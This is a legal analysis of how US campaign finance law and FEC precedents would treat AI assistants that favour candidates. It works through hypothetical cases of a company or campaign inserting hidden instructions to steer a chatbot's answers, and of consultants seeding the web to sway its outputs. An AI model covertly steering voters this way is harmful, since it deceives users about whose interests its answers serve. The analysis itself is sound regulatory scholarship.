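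The FEC has not been consistent about what kind of explanation it accepts. In the Twitter case it examined the specific decision to block the links, while in the Gmail case it accepted the filter's overall purpose as enough. The difference is understandable, because a Twitter team had made a decision about the Post articles and nobody had shown that anyone at Google made one about Republican emails. On that reading, Gmail is the better precedent for unplanned skew and Twitter for deliberate tuning, though the FEC has not drawn this distinction itself.

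### Where the commercial-purpose rule came from

The FEC developed the rule case by case. In 1994 it took no action over a business that sold tapes featuring presidential candidates, because an "indirect benefit" to the candidates did not turn sales into contributions. In 2005 it reached the same result for the companies that distributed and marketed *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's film attacking President George W. Bush. It later cleared World Wrestling Entertainment after an executive asked a newspaper to retract a negative article about Linda McMahon, a Senate candidate who had run the company. It accepted that the company was defending its own reputation.

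The rule also comes from a series of advisory opinions, in which the FEC tells someone in advance whether a plan would be legal. Several dealt with companies that wanted campaigns as customers. In 2004 the FEC told Meetup, a website for organising gatherings, that it could serve campaigns on the same terms as the public. In 2012 it told AT&T that a vendor does not make a contribution if its dealings with campaigns reflect "commercial considerations". Vendors could also turn some campaigns away, as long as they used objective business criteria.

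In 2017 the FEC applied this reasoning to an openly partisan product. Two entrepreneurs, Stein and Gottlieb, planned an app to help people donate to candidates. They intended to feature only Democrats and market the app to Democratic users, because they thought this was the best way to attract customers. The FEC decided that favouring one party for that reason was not a contribution (Advisory Opinion 2017-06). A company that sold a conservative assistant to conservatives could make a similar argument.

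In 2018, Microsoft asked the FEC whether it could offer free account security to customers at particular risk of election-related hacking, including campaigns. Free services to a campaign are normally in-kind contributions, like the printer's free leaflets. But a hacked campaign account would embarrass Microsoft, and the FEC concluded that reasonable efforts to protect its brand were not contributions (Advisory Opinion 2018-11). Microsoft therefore had a commercial reason to offer the service even though campaigns wouldn't pay for it. The FEC later relied on this opinion in all three of the cases above, though its Google Search decision misnumbers it as 2012-11.

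Google then asked the FEC to let it test a way for political emails to bypass its usual spam filter. Candidates, parties and certain other political committees could join if they had registered with the FEC and met security requirements. The FEC's *Certification* (2022) for Advisory Opinion 2022-14 shows that the commissioners approved the plan 4–1 that August, after rejecting an alternative draft. They accepted that Google wanted to protect its brand and collect data to improve Gmail.

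Five months later, the FEC cited that opinion to support its decision on the Gmail complaint. It reasoned that if Google had a commercial reason to exempt campaigns from the filter, it also had one for the filter itself. This inference is weak, because a company can have a business reason for changing a product without having had one for every earlier feature. The rule also gives companies a lot of freedom, since the FEC accepted that Google was protecting its business both when it filtered campaign emails and when it let them through.

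The older vendor opinions concerned the terms on which companies did business with campaigns. The Twitter and Google complaints concerned treatment that no campaign had allegedly paid for, and the companies said it was meant to please users and advertisers. An assistant's answers about Quill and Drabek would be closer to the Twitter and Google cases, unless a campaign was paying for them.

### Which documents count

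People on both sides quote these files selectively, and the documents in them do not carry equal weight.

| Document | Who approves or signs it | What weight it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion | At least four commissioners | Protects whoever asked for it, and others whose facts are materially the same |
| Factual and Legal Analysis | At least four commissioners, once approved | Gives the FEC's official reasons in an enforcement case |
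| First General Counsel's Report | The FEC's lawyers | Recommends an outcome, which the commissioners may reject |
| Statement of reasons | The commissioners who sign it | Explains their own votes; can become the basis for a court's review after a tie |

The staff's draft can differ from the version the commissioners approve. In the Google Search case, the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* included a paragraph on a vendor's freedom to choose its political customers. The final analysis left it out after edits from the Democratic commissioners' offices. The same principle appears in the approved Twitter and Gmail decisions, so the omission doesn't mean the FEC had abandoned the principle.

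A complaint needs four votes to proceed, so a three-to-three tie defeats it. The three commissioners who blocked the complaint must then explain why. As the court noted in *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission*, their statement becomes the basis for judicial review, even though the other three commissioners disagreed with them.

MUR 7832 only resembles a case of this kind. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, ran for a House seat in Florida in 2020. Twitter gave its blue verification badge to her opponents and refused it to her. Her campaign complained that the badge brought a candidate more attention and donations, and that Twitter had therefore contributed to her opponents. Luna had asked for the badge several times and received mostly stock replies, according to the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* on her case. Twitter told the FEC that it had disciplined her for abusive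 content in August 2019, before she became a candidate.

The FEC's *MUR #7832* records a 6–0 vote that there was no reason to believe Twitter had broken the law, and a 3–3 vote on the analysis written by FEC staff, one short of approval. The public entry, which the FEC has partly redacted, does not explain the split.

In a joint *Statement of Reasons*, five of the six commissioners, including Broussard and Dickerson, wrote that Twitter had credible commercial reasons both for its verification policy and for refusing Luna. Only Cooksey did not sign. The disagreement was therefore not a lasting one about the commercial-purpose rule. The statement is not an approved analysis, but it is good evidence of what a majority thought.

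Two of the five commissioners, Dickerson and Trainor, gave another reason in their own *Statement of Reasons*. They argued that the badge was not a "thing of value" because nobody could buy it and it had no market price. The other commissioners did not need to decide that point. Twitter began selling blue badges the next year, which would make the argument harder to repeat.

### Does the statute support the rule?

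The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the media for liberal bias, objects that the commercial-purpose rule has no basis in the statute. The Act's definition of a contribution indeed does not mention commercial reasons, and when the FEC states the rule in these decisions, it cites its own earlier cases and opinions. An agency that relies on its own precedents could gradually create an exception that Congress never wrote.

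The reply is that Congress did write the relevant limit, because the Act covers only things of value that someone gives "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election. Answering the Gmail complaint, Google (2022) called this limit the foundation of the whole law and argued that an activity with another purpose falls outside it. On this view, a business reason is evidence that the company was not trying to influence an election, rather than grounds for a separate commercial exception.

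This seems right, within limits. A spam filter that a company built to stop spam is a good candidate for what a purpose requirement should exclude. Without that requirement, a company could make an illegal contribution by accident, and any product that affected two campaigns unequally might be unlawful.

But the reply works only if the company's purpose was commercial and not political, and a company can have both purposes. Suppose Lantern's chief executive tells engineers to bring up Drabek's lawsuits because he wants Drabek to lose, and also because Drabek's critics are Lantern's best customers. The definition does not specify whether the commercial reason cancels the political one. Google's lawyers cited a test that would help him, under which an activity is not for the purpose of influencing an election if it has "specific and significant" aspects unrelated to the election. Under a generous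 reading of that test, almost anything a company did to its main product would pass.

Trainor and Allen Dickerson, another Republican commissioner, took a narrower position in the Twitter case. They wrote in their *Supplemental Statement of Reasons* that a commercial decision need not be politically neutral or part of an even-handed pattern, provided that the company did not act "for the purpose of encouraging Americans to vote one way or another". The chief executive's instruction would seem to fail that condition, even if it increased sales.

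They were also cautious because social media companies make decisions about billions of posts, and in that much data even well-meaning people may see political intent where there is none. A thorough investigation would be extremely costly and invasive, and a partial one could mislead. They thought Congress should decide whether to regulate such companies.

This concern applies well to skew from an assistant's training data, where there may be no decision to investigate. It applies less well to Cases 3 and 4, because a hidden instruction is a short text that someone wrote, and investigators could read it without reconstructing billions of choices.

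### What the cases leave undecided

Most of these disputes concern how a company handled other people's content. Twitter blocked links to a newspaper, Google ranked websites and videos, and Gmail sorted campaigns' emails. The main exception is the labels Twitter wrote for Trump's tweets. The FEC accepted that Twitter may have spent corporate resources on them, but found no sign of contact with Biden's campaign and saw a commercial motive. Twitter wrote in the labels that claims of fraud were disputed and that the Associated Press had called the race for Biden, but it did not praise Biden or ask anyone to vote for him.

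An assistant that answers "Quill" has written the recommendation itself. Its maker could still argue that it built the product to give users what they ask for, which would be a strong defence in Case 2, where the voter requested a recommendation. These decisions do not limit the commercial-purpose rule to other people's content, but the FEC has not had to decide whether a company can rely on the rule when its own product writes the argument for a candidate.

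None of these companies admitted to a political motive, either. Twitter and Google both denied having one, and the FEC found their denials credible. An email in which Lantern's chief executive wrote "I want Drabek to lose" would remove the main reason those companies won. The commissioners who heard the Twitter case would probably have split over such an email. Cooksey would have protected a platform's editorial choices "even if done with a political motive or bias", and Dickerson and Trainor also thought that the press exemption covered Twitter. Together they held three of the six seats, enough to block an investigation. The other three never said how they would treat a company that admitted to a political motive.

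## When would an assistant's steering be a contribution or an expenditure?

Steering is an illegal corporate contribution if it is worth something to a campaign, the company did it to influence a federal election, and the campaign was involved. If the campaign was not involved, the steering can at most be an expenditure, which an American company may make without limit but may have to report. Lawyers would have to argue these points from cases about quite different activities, including an open letter, a door-knocking operation and a group of paid internet commenters.

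### Is a favourable answer a "thing of value"?

The Act covers gifts of "anything of value". The FEC's lawyers and three of its commissioners disagreed about what those words cover in 2024, in MURs 8123 and 8182. In October 2020 Antony Blinken, then an adviser to Joe Biden's campaign, contacted Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, about the New York Post's stories about Hunter Biden's laptop. Morell drafted a letter suggesting that the stories were Russian disinformation. Fifty-one people signed it and Politico published it. The complainants argued that the letter was an unreported gift to Biden's campaign.

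All the commissioners voted to dismiss, but their reasons differed. The FEC's lawyers wrote that "anything of value" calls for "a broad, case-by-case application". They assumed for the sake of argument that the letter had value and relied on exemptions for volunteers and for unpaid internet activity.

The three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, thought the phrase covers only goods and services with a market price. They pointed out that people buy and sell all of the regulation's examples, such as equipment, personnel, advertising services and mailing lists. The lawyers replied that the regulation doesn't limit in-kind contributions to those examples. The commissioners answered that the open-ended wording is weak evidence, because no regulator could list everything for sale. Morell was not in the business of selling open letters, so in their view he gave the campaign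 nothing that the Act covers. Members of this group had earlier applied the same reasoning to a president's request that a foreign leader open an investigation, and to a barely legible company logo on a shirt.

Their view is practical because the Act sets limits in dollars, and nobody can apply a $3,500 limit to something without a price. Oddly, though, their view would exempt from the law any favour so unusual that nobody sells it, however much it helped the candidate.

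On the lawyers' reading, favourable answers from a popular assistant would easily count as valuable. On the commissioners' reading, someone would have to put a price on them. Firms such as CampSight and Visigent already charge for trying to change what chatbots say, but they don't sell the answers themselves. The engineers' labour is a more promising basis for a price. AI developers charge business customers to customise models, and in Case 4 Lantern's engineers do that kind of work for Quill's campaign for free, so even the commissioners' reading probably covers it. In Case 1, where the skew came from training data, the company performed no service that anyone could price.

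It doesn't matter that no money changes hands in Case 4. Judge Pillard (2024), in *Campaign Legal Center and Catherine Hinckley Kelley v. Federal Election Commission*, wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the law covers the usual value of a coordinated gift, even when the giver is a media owner who spent nothing to provide it.

If Lantern's maker also sent Quill's campaign free summaries of what voters were asking about her, the summaries would much more clearly be a contribution. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024) concerned a Texas group that wanted to give candidates the data it had collected from voters. The FEC concluded that providing the data for less than its market value would be an in-kind contribution.

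### Proving a political purpose

A valuable favour from a company is a contribution only if the company did it to influence an election. In a case about legal services for Chris Van Hollen's Senate campaign, the FEC dismissed the complaint because it saw no "objective or subjective indication" of that purpose. Subjective evidence shows what people at the company wanted, and objective evidence is conduct that makes little sense unless they wanted to influence an election.

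The chief executive's email saying "I want Drabek to lose" would be subjective evidence. Without it, an investigator could compare the company's conduct with the kind of facts that helped Twitter in the laptop case. Twitter had written its policies before the Post's stories appeared and had labeled about 300,000 tweets besides Trump's. Its head of US public policy swore that, to her knowledge, Biden's campaign had not contacted anyone at the company before Twitter enforced the policies. An instruction about Drabek would look far worse if engineers added it after he entered the race and removed it the day after the election. It would look worse still if Quill had also been sued and Lantern never mentioned that suit.

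A published promise of neutrality could also become evidence against the company. If Lantern's maker publicly says it treats candidates alike, a secret exception for Drabek departs from its own policy and needs an explanation. A company that openly sold a partisan assistant would be harder to accuse on this ground because it would be doing what it advertised.

A hidden instruction that names a candidate doesn't by itself prove that the company meant to influence the election. Amazon's manual overrides named Trump and Biden, apparently to keep Alexa out of politics. An investigator would have to consider what the company told the assistant to do and why. "Decline to discuss Drabek" could be clumsy caution, especially if the engineers forgot to add Quill. "Mention Drabek's lawsuits whenever a user brings him up" is much harder to explain as caution.

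Case 1 would also change if an employee discovered in September that Lantern favours Quill, and the chief executive cancelled the planned correction because he liked the effect. The company still wouldn't have tuned anything, but its chief executive would have made a decision for a political reason. The FEC has not ruled on whether knowingly leaving a skew in place amounts to giving something. A complainant would probably struggle to show that it does, because the company would have spent no extra money and provided no new service.

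### Does a company's election spending prove anything?

People in the AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

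Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Stan also lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna as major donors. Public First favours tighter safeguards and draws substantial support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not be used on elections.

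Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and lost the Democratic primary for the state's 12th Congressional District. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

Suppose Lantern's chief executive had paid for ads against a candidate, and Lantern disparaged the same candidate in the same weeks. The payments would be evidence that he wanted the candidate to lose, but not that anyone had altered Lantern. The complaint against Twitter cited executives' political donations, but the FEC found no reason to believe that the company had broken the law. A chief executive who can lawfully spend millions on ads also has less need to tamper with a product.

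A match across many races would be more persuasive. Both networks have one arm for each party, so a general bias towards Democrats or Republicans would not reproduce either network's list of candidates. If an assistant favoured most of a donor's chosen candidates in both parties, the match would be hard to explain as coincidence. Even then, the assistant could have learned to favour them without any help from its maker, because a super PAC's ads and the news coverage they attract put more material about a candidate online.

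The company might also argue that it had a business reason for steering voters, because friendlier legislators would pass rules that make it more profitable. The commercial-purpose rule can't sensibly cover that reason. Many corporate political gifts have the same aim, so if the rule did cover it, the ban on corporate contributions would apply to very little.

### Tuning at a campaign's request

Case 4 looks like the easiest for a regulator. Quill's campaign manager asked for help and supplied talking points, which meets the conduct part of the FEC's test for coordinated communications. The company paid the engineers, which probably meets the payment part.

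The content part is difficult to meet because it applies only to electioneering communications and public communications. In the Twitter case, the FEC found that the company's labels on Trump's tweets were neither, because they were on the internet and Twitter had put them on its own site without paying anyone for placement. Lantern's answers appear in its maker's own app, so they may fail the content part for the same reason.

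In March 2024, in the same Texas opinion, the FEC decided that the more general rule on spending in cooperation with a campaign does not cover what the test for messages misses. Texas Majority PAC, a group that works to elect Democrats in the state, wanted to hire people to knock on voters' doors with leaflets and a script. It planned to consult federal candidates about the operation, and the script might expressly urge people to vote for them.

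The FEC concluded that a doorstep conversation is not a public communication, so the leaflets and script could not be coordinated communications. It also concluded that the general rule did not apply, because that rule covers only spending "not made for communications". A group could therefore plan the canvass with a candidate and pay for it without making a contribution.

Lantern's maker would want the same treatment, and would describe each answer as a communication and the tuning as the cost of producing it. But the opinion protects only people whose facts match in every material respect, and these facts differ. Texas Majority PAC's money went solely into producing and distributing particular messages. Retraining alters a product that people use for many other things, so it looks more like a service to the campaign.

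The group also told the FEC that it would not republish any federal candidate's campaign material. Under a separate provision, paying to republish such material counts as a contribution. Quill's talking points are in Lantern's instructions, so the company would risk making a contribution if Lantern repeated them nearly word for word. Republication would be harder to show if Lantern only put the same ideas in its own words.

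A court may set the opinion itself aside. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog, and the Campaign Legal Center sued over it on 6 May (CREW, 2026). The complaint argues that the Act treats all coordinated expenditures as in-kind contributions, and that the FEC had conceded that these payments were expenditures (Campaign Legal Center, 2026). This is the better reading of the Act's text, because Congress wrote that spending in cooperation with a candidate, or at the candidate's request, is a contribution, and it made no general exception for messages. If the court agrees, Lantern's maker would lose its best defence in Case 4.

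The Campaign Legal Center has already won a related argument. Correct the Record, a political committee, allegedly spent close to $6 million in coordination with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. It staffed a 30-person "war room" during her testimony to Congress, commissioned a poll during a primary debate and hired people to "go after Clinton critics" online. It reported none of this as a contribution, on the theory that all its work fed into unpaid internet posts, which FEC rules exempt. Two commissioners accepted much of that theory, two did not, and the FEC dismissed the complaint.

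A three-judge panel that included Pillard held in 2024 that the exemption does not cover costs "only tangentially related" to an eventual post. The cost of a poll, for example, isn't exempt just because someone publishes the results online. But the Campaign Legal Center apparently accepted that some direct costs are exempt, such as the cost of producing a video that will be posted for free.

Writing Lantern's hidden instruction resembles making the video. But if the company also paid for a poll to find out which of Drabek's lawsuits bothered voters most, the poll could be a contribution even if the assistant's answers were exempt. The ruling had little effect on the group Correct the Record itself. The FEC (2024) reports that the commissioners dismissed the complaint again, that a district court accepted the dismissal in January 2025, and that the plaintiffs appealed the next month.

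### What the 2026 party-spending ruling changes

The Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) does not directly help Lantern's maker, because it lifted the limits only for political parties, but its reasoning could matter more. The majority wanted "rigorous" review of contribution limits and refused to rely on speculation about corruption. A company could use the same language to attack the ban on corporate contributions, particularly if nobody could show that it expected an official favour from Quill. But the majority thought the party limits unnecessary partly because the limits on direct contributions were still in force, so it would be strange to read the decision as an argument against those remaining limits.

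Quill's party does gain from the ruling in Case 5. Before it, the limit on what a national party could spend in coordination with a Senate candidate in 2026 ranged from $130,600 to $4,071,800, depending on the state. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) explains that a party may now spend any amount with the candidate's input. Quill's party could buy better placement in Lantern's answers, at the normal price, and let Quill's campaign write the brief.

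### Steering without a campaign's help

In Case 3 the chief executive acts alone, and the law is far more permissive. *Citizens United* protects a corporation's independent spending on the theory that a candidate who had no part in the spending has not traded anything for it. Federal campaign finance law would therefore allow Lantern's maker to instruct Lantern to tell every user to vote for Quill.

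If the company is not a political committee, the Act would require it to report the cost once its independent expenditures on an election exceed $250 in a calendar year. If it spends $10,000 or more on a race through the twentieth day before the election, it must report within 48 hours. After that, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. The company must name the candidate it supports or opposes and certify, under penalty of perjury, that it did not coordinate with a campaign.

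This duty applies only to express advocacy, and the instruction in Case 3 probably doesn't produce any. Lantern brings up Drabek's lawsuits but never tells anyone to vote against him, so a reasonable person could read its answer as information. Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor also wrote that courts have limited expenditures to spending that is "unambiguously campaign related", which would give the company another defence. The chief executive could therefore avoid reporting by leaving out any call to vote, even if mentioning the lawsuits hurt Drabek more than openly endorsing Quill would.

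In Case 2, by contrast, "Based on what you've told me, vote for Quill" is about as express as advocacy can be, but the company wasn't trying to elect her. It built a product that answers questions, and this voter asked for a recommendation. A single answer costs very little, although a complainant could add up thousands of them to pass the $250 reporting threshold. The company's purpose should still decide whether the answers count as expenditures, because otherwise the company would owe the FEC a report whenever enough users asked for a recommendation and got one.

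### Foreign owners

Foreign nationals may not make contributions or independent expenditures in federal, state or local elections, so the freedom that *Citizens United* gave American companies does not extend to them. A company is a foreign national if it is organised under foreign law or has its principal place of business abroad. The Chinese company behind DeepSeek and the French company Mistral are both foreign nationals. If either told its assistant to urge Americans to vote for Quill, it would break the law even if it never spoke to her campaign.

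An American subsidiary of a foreign company is not automatically a foreign national, but FEC rules bar foreign nationals from taking part in the subsidiary's decisions about election spending, and the foreign parent may not supply the money. The bar on participation also applies to wholly American companies. If a Lantern manager who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident helped decide to promote Quill, an otherwise lawful expenditure could become illegal. It is less clear whether the bar would cover an engineer who only typed in an instruction that others had chosen.

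In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a three-judge court upheld the ban but read its restriction on independent spending as covering only express advocacy. Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote that opinion, later wrote the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on party spending. Under *Bluman*, a foreign assistant that kept mentioning Drabek's lawsuits might be lawful if it never told anyone how to vote and no campaign was involved. Unplanned skew would not be an expenditure either, because a foreign company's spending must also have an electoral purpose to count as one.

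An American firm that builds an assistant on a downloadable Chinese model does not become a foreign national by doing so. But if the Chinese developer had deliberately trained the model to promote Quill, it might have made an illegal expenditure, and the American firm might be an unwitting distributor. No court or regulator appears to have considered that arrangement.

### What is the steering worth?

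Suppose Lantern's maker spends $400,000 retraining Lantern at the request of Quill's campaign, and the retraining leads to 2 million conversations that favour her. An online advertiser would pay, say, $20 to show an ad a thousand times. The two obvious ways of valuing the gift then give very different results:

- By cost, the company gave Quill $400,000.
- By the price of equivalent advertising, it gave her 2,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $20 = $40,000.

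Both amounts have legal support. Pillard explained that the law treats money spent on a coordinated communication like money given to the candidate, which supports $400,000. For a gift of services, the FEC uses the "usual and normal charge", meaning the commercially reasonable rate at the time. That could be $40,000 if the service is advertising. If the service is engineering, it would be what another firm would charge to retrain a model, perhaps close to $400,000.

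Neither figure measures how much the steering helped. An ad view may last a second, while a conversation can last several minutes and respond to the voter's own concerns. If campaigns would pay 50 cents for each of the 2 million conversations, the gift would be worth $1 million. Cost can also greatly understate the gift's value. The hidden instruction in Case 3 might take an engineer ten minutes to write, so a company could steer all of those conversations for less than $100.

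The choice of valuation hardly affects whether Case 4 is legal, because a corporation may not give a federal candidate anything, whether it is worth $40,000 or $400,000. The amount would affect penalties and what the campaign had to report. An individual may give up to $3,500 per election, so the valuation could affect legality if a programmer used her own time and money to build a small assistant for Quill. Even then, the FEC's rules exempt much unpaid internet work by individuals.

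In Case 5, however, the valuation can determine whether anyone broke the law. A campaign may buy things from a corporation if it pays the normal price, and campaigns already buy AI services this way. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* (2026) found that Colin Allred's Senate campaign in Texas had spent $191.88 on the transcription service Otter.ai, and a congressional campaign in Washington state $220.70 on ChatGPT. Prices for such subscriptions are public.

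Suppose instead that Quill's campaign pays Lantern's maker $40,000 for the retraining. If $40,000 is the normal charge, this is an ordinary purchase that the campaign only has to report. If the normal charge is $400,000, the company has given Quill an illegal discount of $360,000. The company could easily defend its charge if it sold the same service to every campaign from a price list, but if it had made a single private deal with Quill, it would have no other sales to compare.

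In the second version of Case 5, the campaign pays a consultant to fill the web with pages about Quill and reports the payment. It owes Lantern's maker nothing, and the company has not given Quill anything by letting its assistant search the web as usual.

### Likely results

The table assumes a federal race and applies the statute as it stands, leaving aside the press exemption and other constitutional defences.

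| Case | Likely result if an American company makes the assistant | If a foreign company makes it | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Skew nobody planned | Neither a contribution nor an expenditure, because nobody meant to influence the election | The same | Whether leaving a known skew in place for political reasons changes the result |
| 2. A recommendation the user asked for | Probably neither, because the company is serving its user | Probably the same | Whether an assistant's "vote for Quill" can count as the company's own express advocacy |
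| 3. Deliberate tuning by the company alone | Lawful; the company must report the cost if the answers expressly tell people how to vote and it passes the threshold | Illegal if the answers expressly tell people how to vote; otherwise possibly lawful | Whether repeated one-sided answers can be express advocacy without a call to vote |
| 4. Deliberate tuning together with a campaign | An illegal contribution on the better reading of the Act, but the FEC's 2024 canvassing opinion offers a serious defence | The same, and the stricter foreign ban also applies | Whether tuning is a service to the campaign or only the cost of a message; whether paraphrased talking points count as republished |
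| 5. The campaign pays the assistant's maker | Lawful at the normal price, and the campaign reports the payment; any discount is an illegal contribution | The same; a campaign may buy from a foreign supplier at the normal price | What the normal price of a favourable answer is |
| 5. The campaign pays a consultant to seed the web | Lawful campaign spending, which the campaign reports; the assistant's maker has given nothing | The same | Little, unless the assistant's maker knowingly helps |

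## Can a chatbot's answer be an electioneering communication?

A chatbot's answer can't be an electioneering communication under current federal law, because the term covers only broadcast, cable and satellite messages. Without that limit, the category would suit an AI assistant better than the law of contributions does, since nobody would have to prove what the company wanted or that it had spoken to a campaign.

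### The four federal tests

Suppose a voter asks Lantern about housing three weeks before the general election, and Lantern replies that Quill has a detailed plan and Drabek has none. The eCFR regulation *Electioneering communication* sets four tests for such a message.

The first test is whether a television station, radio station, cable television system or satellite system distributes the message. Lantern's reply fails this test because it travels over the internet, and the regulation expressly exempts internet communications, along with print and telephone calls. The exemption applies even if the voter gets internet service from a cable company. Alexa's answers about Harris would have failed too, although a smart speaker may sound like a radio. If a group bought radio time and played a recording of Lantern praising Quill, the recording would pass this test because it would be an ordinary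 radio ad, regardless of who or what wrote the script.

Second, the message must clearly identify a candidate, and Lantern's reply does. A nickname, a photograph or a phrase such as "the incumbent" is also enough. Even "she has the better record" might count if the voter had just typed Quill's name.

The third is timing. The communication must appear within 60 days before a general election, or within 30 days before a primary or nominating convention. Lantern answers questions every day, so some of its answers will always fall inside these periods. But the exact dates can matter. The video of Alexa's answers spread on 3 September 2024 and Amazon quickly fixed the error, so the Harris answer had probably disappeared before the 60-day period opened on 6 September. An earlier period, before the Democratic convention in August, would have covered the first weeks of her campaign.

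The last test is whether at least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state can receive the message. In general elections, this test applies only to House and Senate races. For radio and television, the FEC counts the people who live within reach of the signal. For cable, it multiplies the number of subscribers by the average household size. With 2.5 people per household, 20,000 subscribers would be enough.

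This method assumes that everyone in the audience can receive the same message. Millions of people in Quill's state can open Lantern, but only one person receives any particular answer, so either every answer passes or none does, depending on which number the regulator uses. A regulator could instead add up all the answers that made the same point about Quill, but it would need Lantern's records and a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers are the same. In Case 3, where the company tunes Lantern on its own, the hidden instruction behind thousands of answers is a single fixed text, but voters never receive it.

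The definition also doesn't require a message to favour anyone. If it were extended to the internet and covered assistants, a balanced comparison of Quill and Drabek in October would qualify as easily as a slanted one. This matters more for assistants, which routinely give neutral accounts of candidates, than for television, where few people pay to broadcast a neutral account of a senator just before an election.

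### Twitter's labels

The FEC applied the definition to a technology company in the 2021 Twitter decision. The complaint described the labels on Trump's tweets about election fraud as "equivalent to offering free advertising" to Biden's campaign. The FEC answered that the labels could not be electioneering communications because Twitter had published them on the internet. It didn't need to discuss the other tests, some of which would also have been hard to meet because Twitter added some of the labels after election day.

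The FEC had no examples of the labels or tweets because neither side supplied any, but it could still decide the point from the medium alone. A complaint that Lantern's answers were electioneering communications could fail just as quickly, without anyone at the FEC reading any of them.

The labels were not "public communications" either, because the term then covered an internet message only if someone had paid to place it on another person's website. The FEC has since amended the definition twice.

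### What counts as a public communication now

The definition matters because it determines which messages need a "Paid for by" notice and affects the coordination rules. After Congress rewrote the law in 2002, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) excluded the entire internet from the definition. A federal court rejected that exclusion in 2004, in *Shays v. FEC*. The FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) then added paid advertising on another person's website, but no other internet communication.

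The first of the two recent amendments took effect on 1 March 2023 and extended "website" to "website, digital device, application, or advertising platform". According to the Federal Election Commission's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022), the aim was to keep up with new technology while still regulating only messages that someone pays to place through a business that another person ordinarily owns or controls. The second amendment, part of the Commission's *Technological Modernization* (2024), took effect a year later. The current text, in the eCFR's *Public communication*, also covers messages "promoted for a fee", meaning that someone pays a site or application to increase the messages' "circulation, prominence, or availability" there.

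Lantern's answers appear in its maker's own app, and nobody has paid to place them, so they are not public communications. The FEC took the same approach to Pray.com, a company that planned online content featuring members of Congress. *FEC OKs Members of Congress Appearing in Online Commercial Content*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the FEC relied mainly on the coordination rule, which applies only to public communications, when it decided that the content would not be an in-kind contribution.

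The analysis may be more complicated if Lantern's maker pays a phone company to install Lantern on its phones, because the maker has then paid a fee for a place on another person's device. But the fee buys a place for the assistant, not for any message about Quill. The internet provision is also part of a broader category, "general public political advertising", and it is hard to describe a private reply from a general-purpose assistant as advertising of that kind.

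By contrast, if Quill's campaign pays Lantern's maker to display an advert below answers about housing (one form of Case 5), the advert is plainly a public communication. The rule should also apply if the campaign pays for Lantern to mention Quill first, since the campaign is paying to make a message more prominent on an application. Lantern's maker would have a weak defence if it replied that no message existed until Lantern wrote it, because a campaign still buys an advert when it pays a newspaper to write one.

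The consultant who fills the web with pages about Quill is a harder case. If the consultant buys space for the pages on other people's websites, as Visigent proposed to do for Mike Minogue's campaign for governor, the federal rule would treat the pages as public communications in a race like Quill's. They would need a notice, but Lantern could repeat their contents without it. The consultant could avoid the notice altogether by paying individuals to post. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported that the FEC's draft of the second amendment covered payments to a platform to boost a post, but added no requirements for influencers paid by a campaign to post on their own accounts.

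### Which messages need a notice

A public communication needs a notice if a political committee makes it, if it expressly advocates a candidate's election or defeat, or if it asks for contributions. Political committees, which include candidates' campaigns, must also put notices on their public websites and on emails when they send more than 500 substantially similar ones.

| What the voter sees | Is it a public communication? | Does it need a notice? |
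|---|---|---|
| Lantern's own answer in its maker's app | No | No, even if it says "vote for Quill", unless Lantern's maker is a political committee |
| A message that Quill's campaign pays to place in Lantern | Yes | Yes |
| A message that a tractor dealership pays to place in Lantern | Yes | Only if it contains express advocacy or asks for contributions |
| A chatbot on Quill's campaign website | No | Yes, on the website |
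| A chatbot in a separate app owned by Quill's campaign | No | Unclear, because the additional rule names only websites and bulk email |

The email rule has a similar gap. If the campaign's chatbot wrote 5,000 emails, each about the recipient's concerns, the campaign could argue that they were not substantially similar.

Where a notice is required, people must be able to read it without clicking on anything or, in an audio-only message, hear it. A shorter notice with a link is acceptable if the medium's built-in limits mean the full one would not fit or would take up more than a quarter of the message. A chatbot can easily add a sentence, so a campaign would struggle to use this exception for a written answer. The notice identifies only who paid. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal rules don't require an advert to disclose that AI produced it.

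### Three answers and express advocacy

An assistant's answers can't be electioneering communications, but spending on them can still be an independent expenditure if they contain express advocacy, which doesn't depend on the medium. Under the regulation in the eCFR, a message is express advocacy if it uses phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", or if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat a candidate.

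"Vote for Quill" passes the first test. If Lantern's maker had tuned it to give that answer in order to help Quill, the company might have to report the cost to the FEC. But the voter would see no notice, because the answer is not a public communication.

"Quill fits your priorities best" is harder to classify. It contains none of the listed phrases, but it is similar to one of the regulation's own examples. "Vote Pro-Life" is express advocacy if it accompanies a list of candidates described as pro-life, because the reader only has to put the two parts together. In a conversation with an assistant, the voter may supply the equivalent of "Vote Pro-Life" herself. If she writes, "I'll vote for whoever builds the most housing. Who is that?" and Lantern answers "Quill", the exchange has the same two parts as the pro-life example, but the company's product wrote only one of them.

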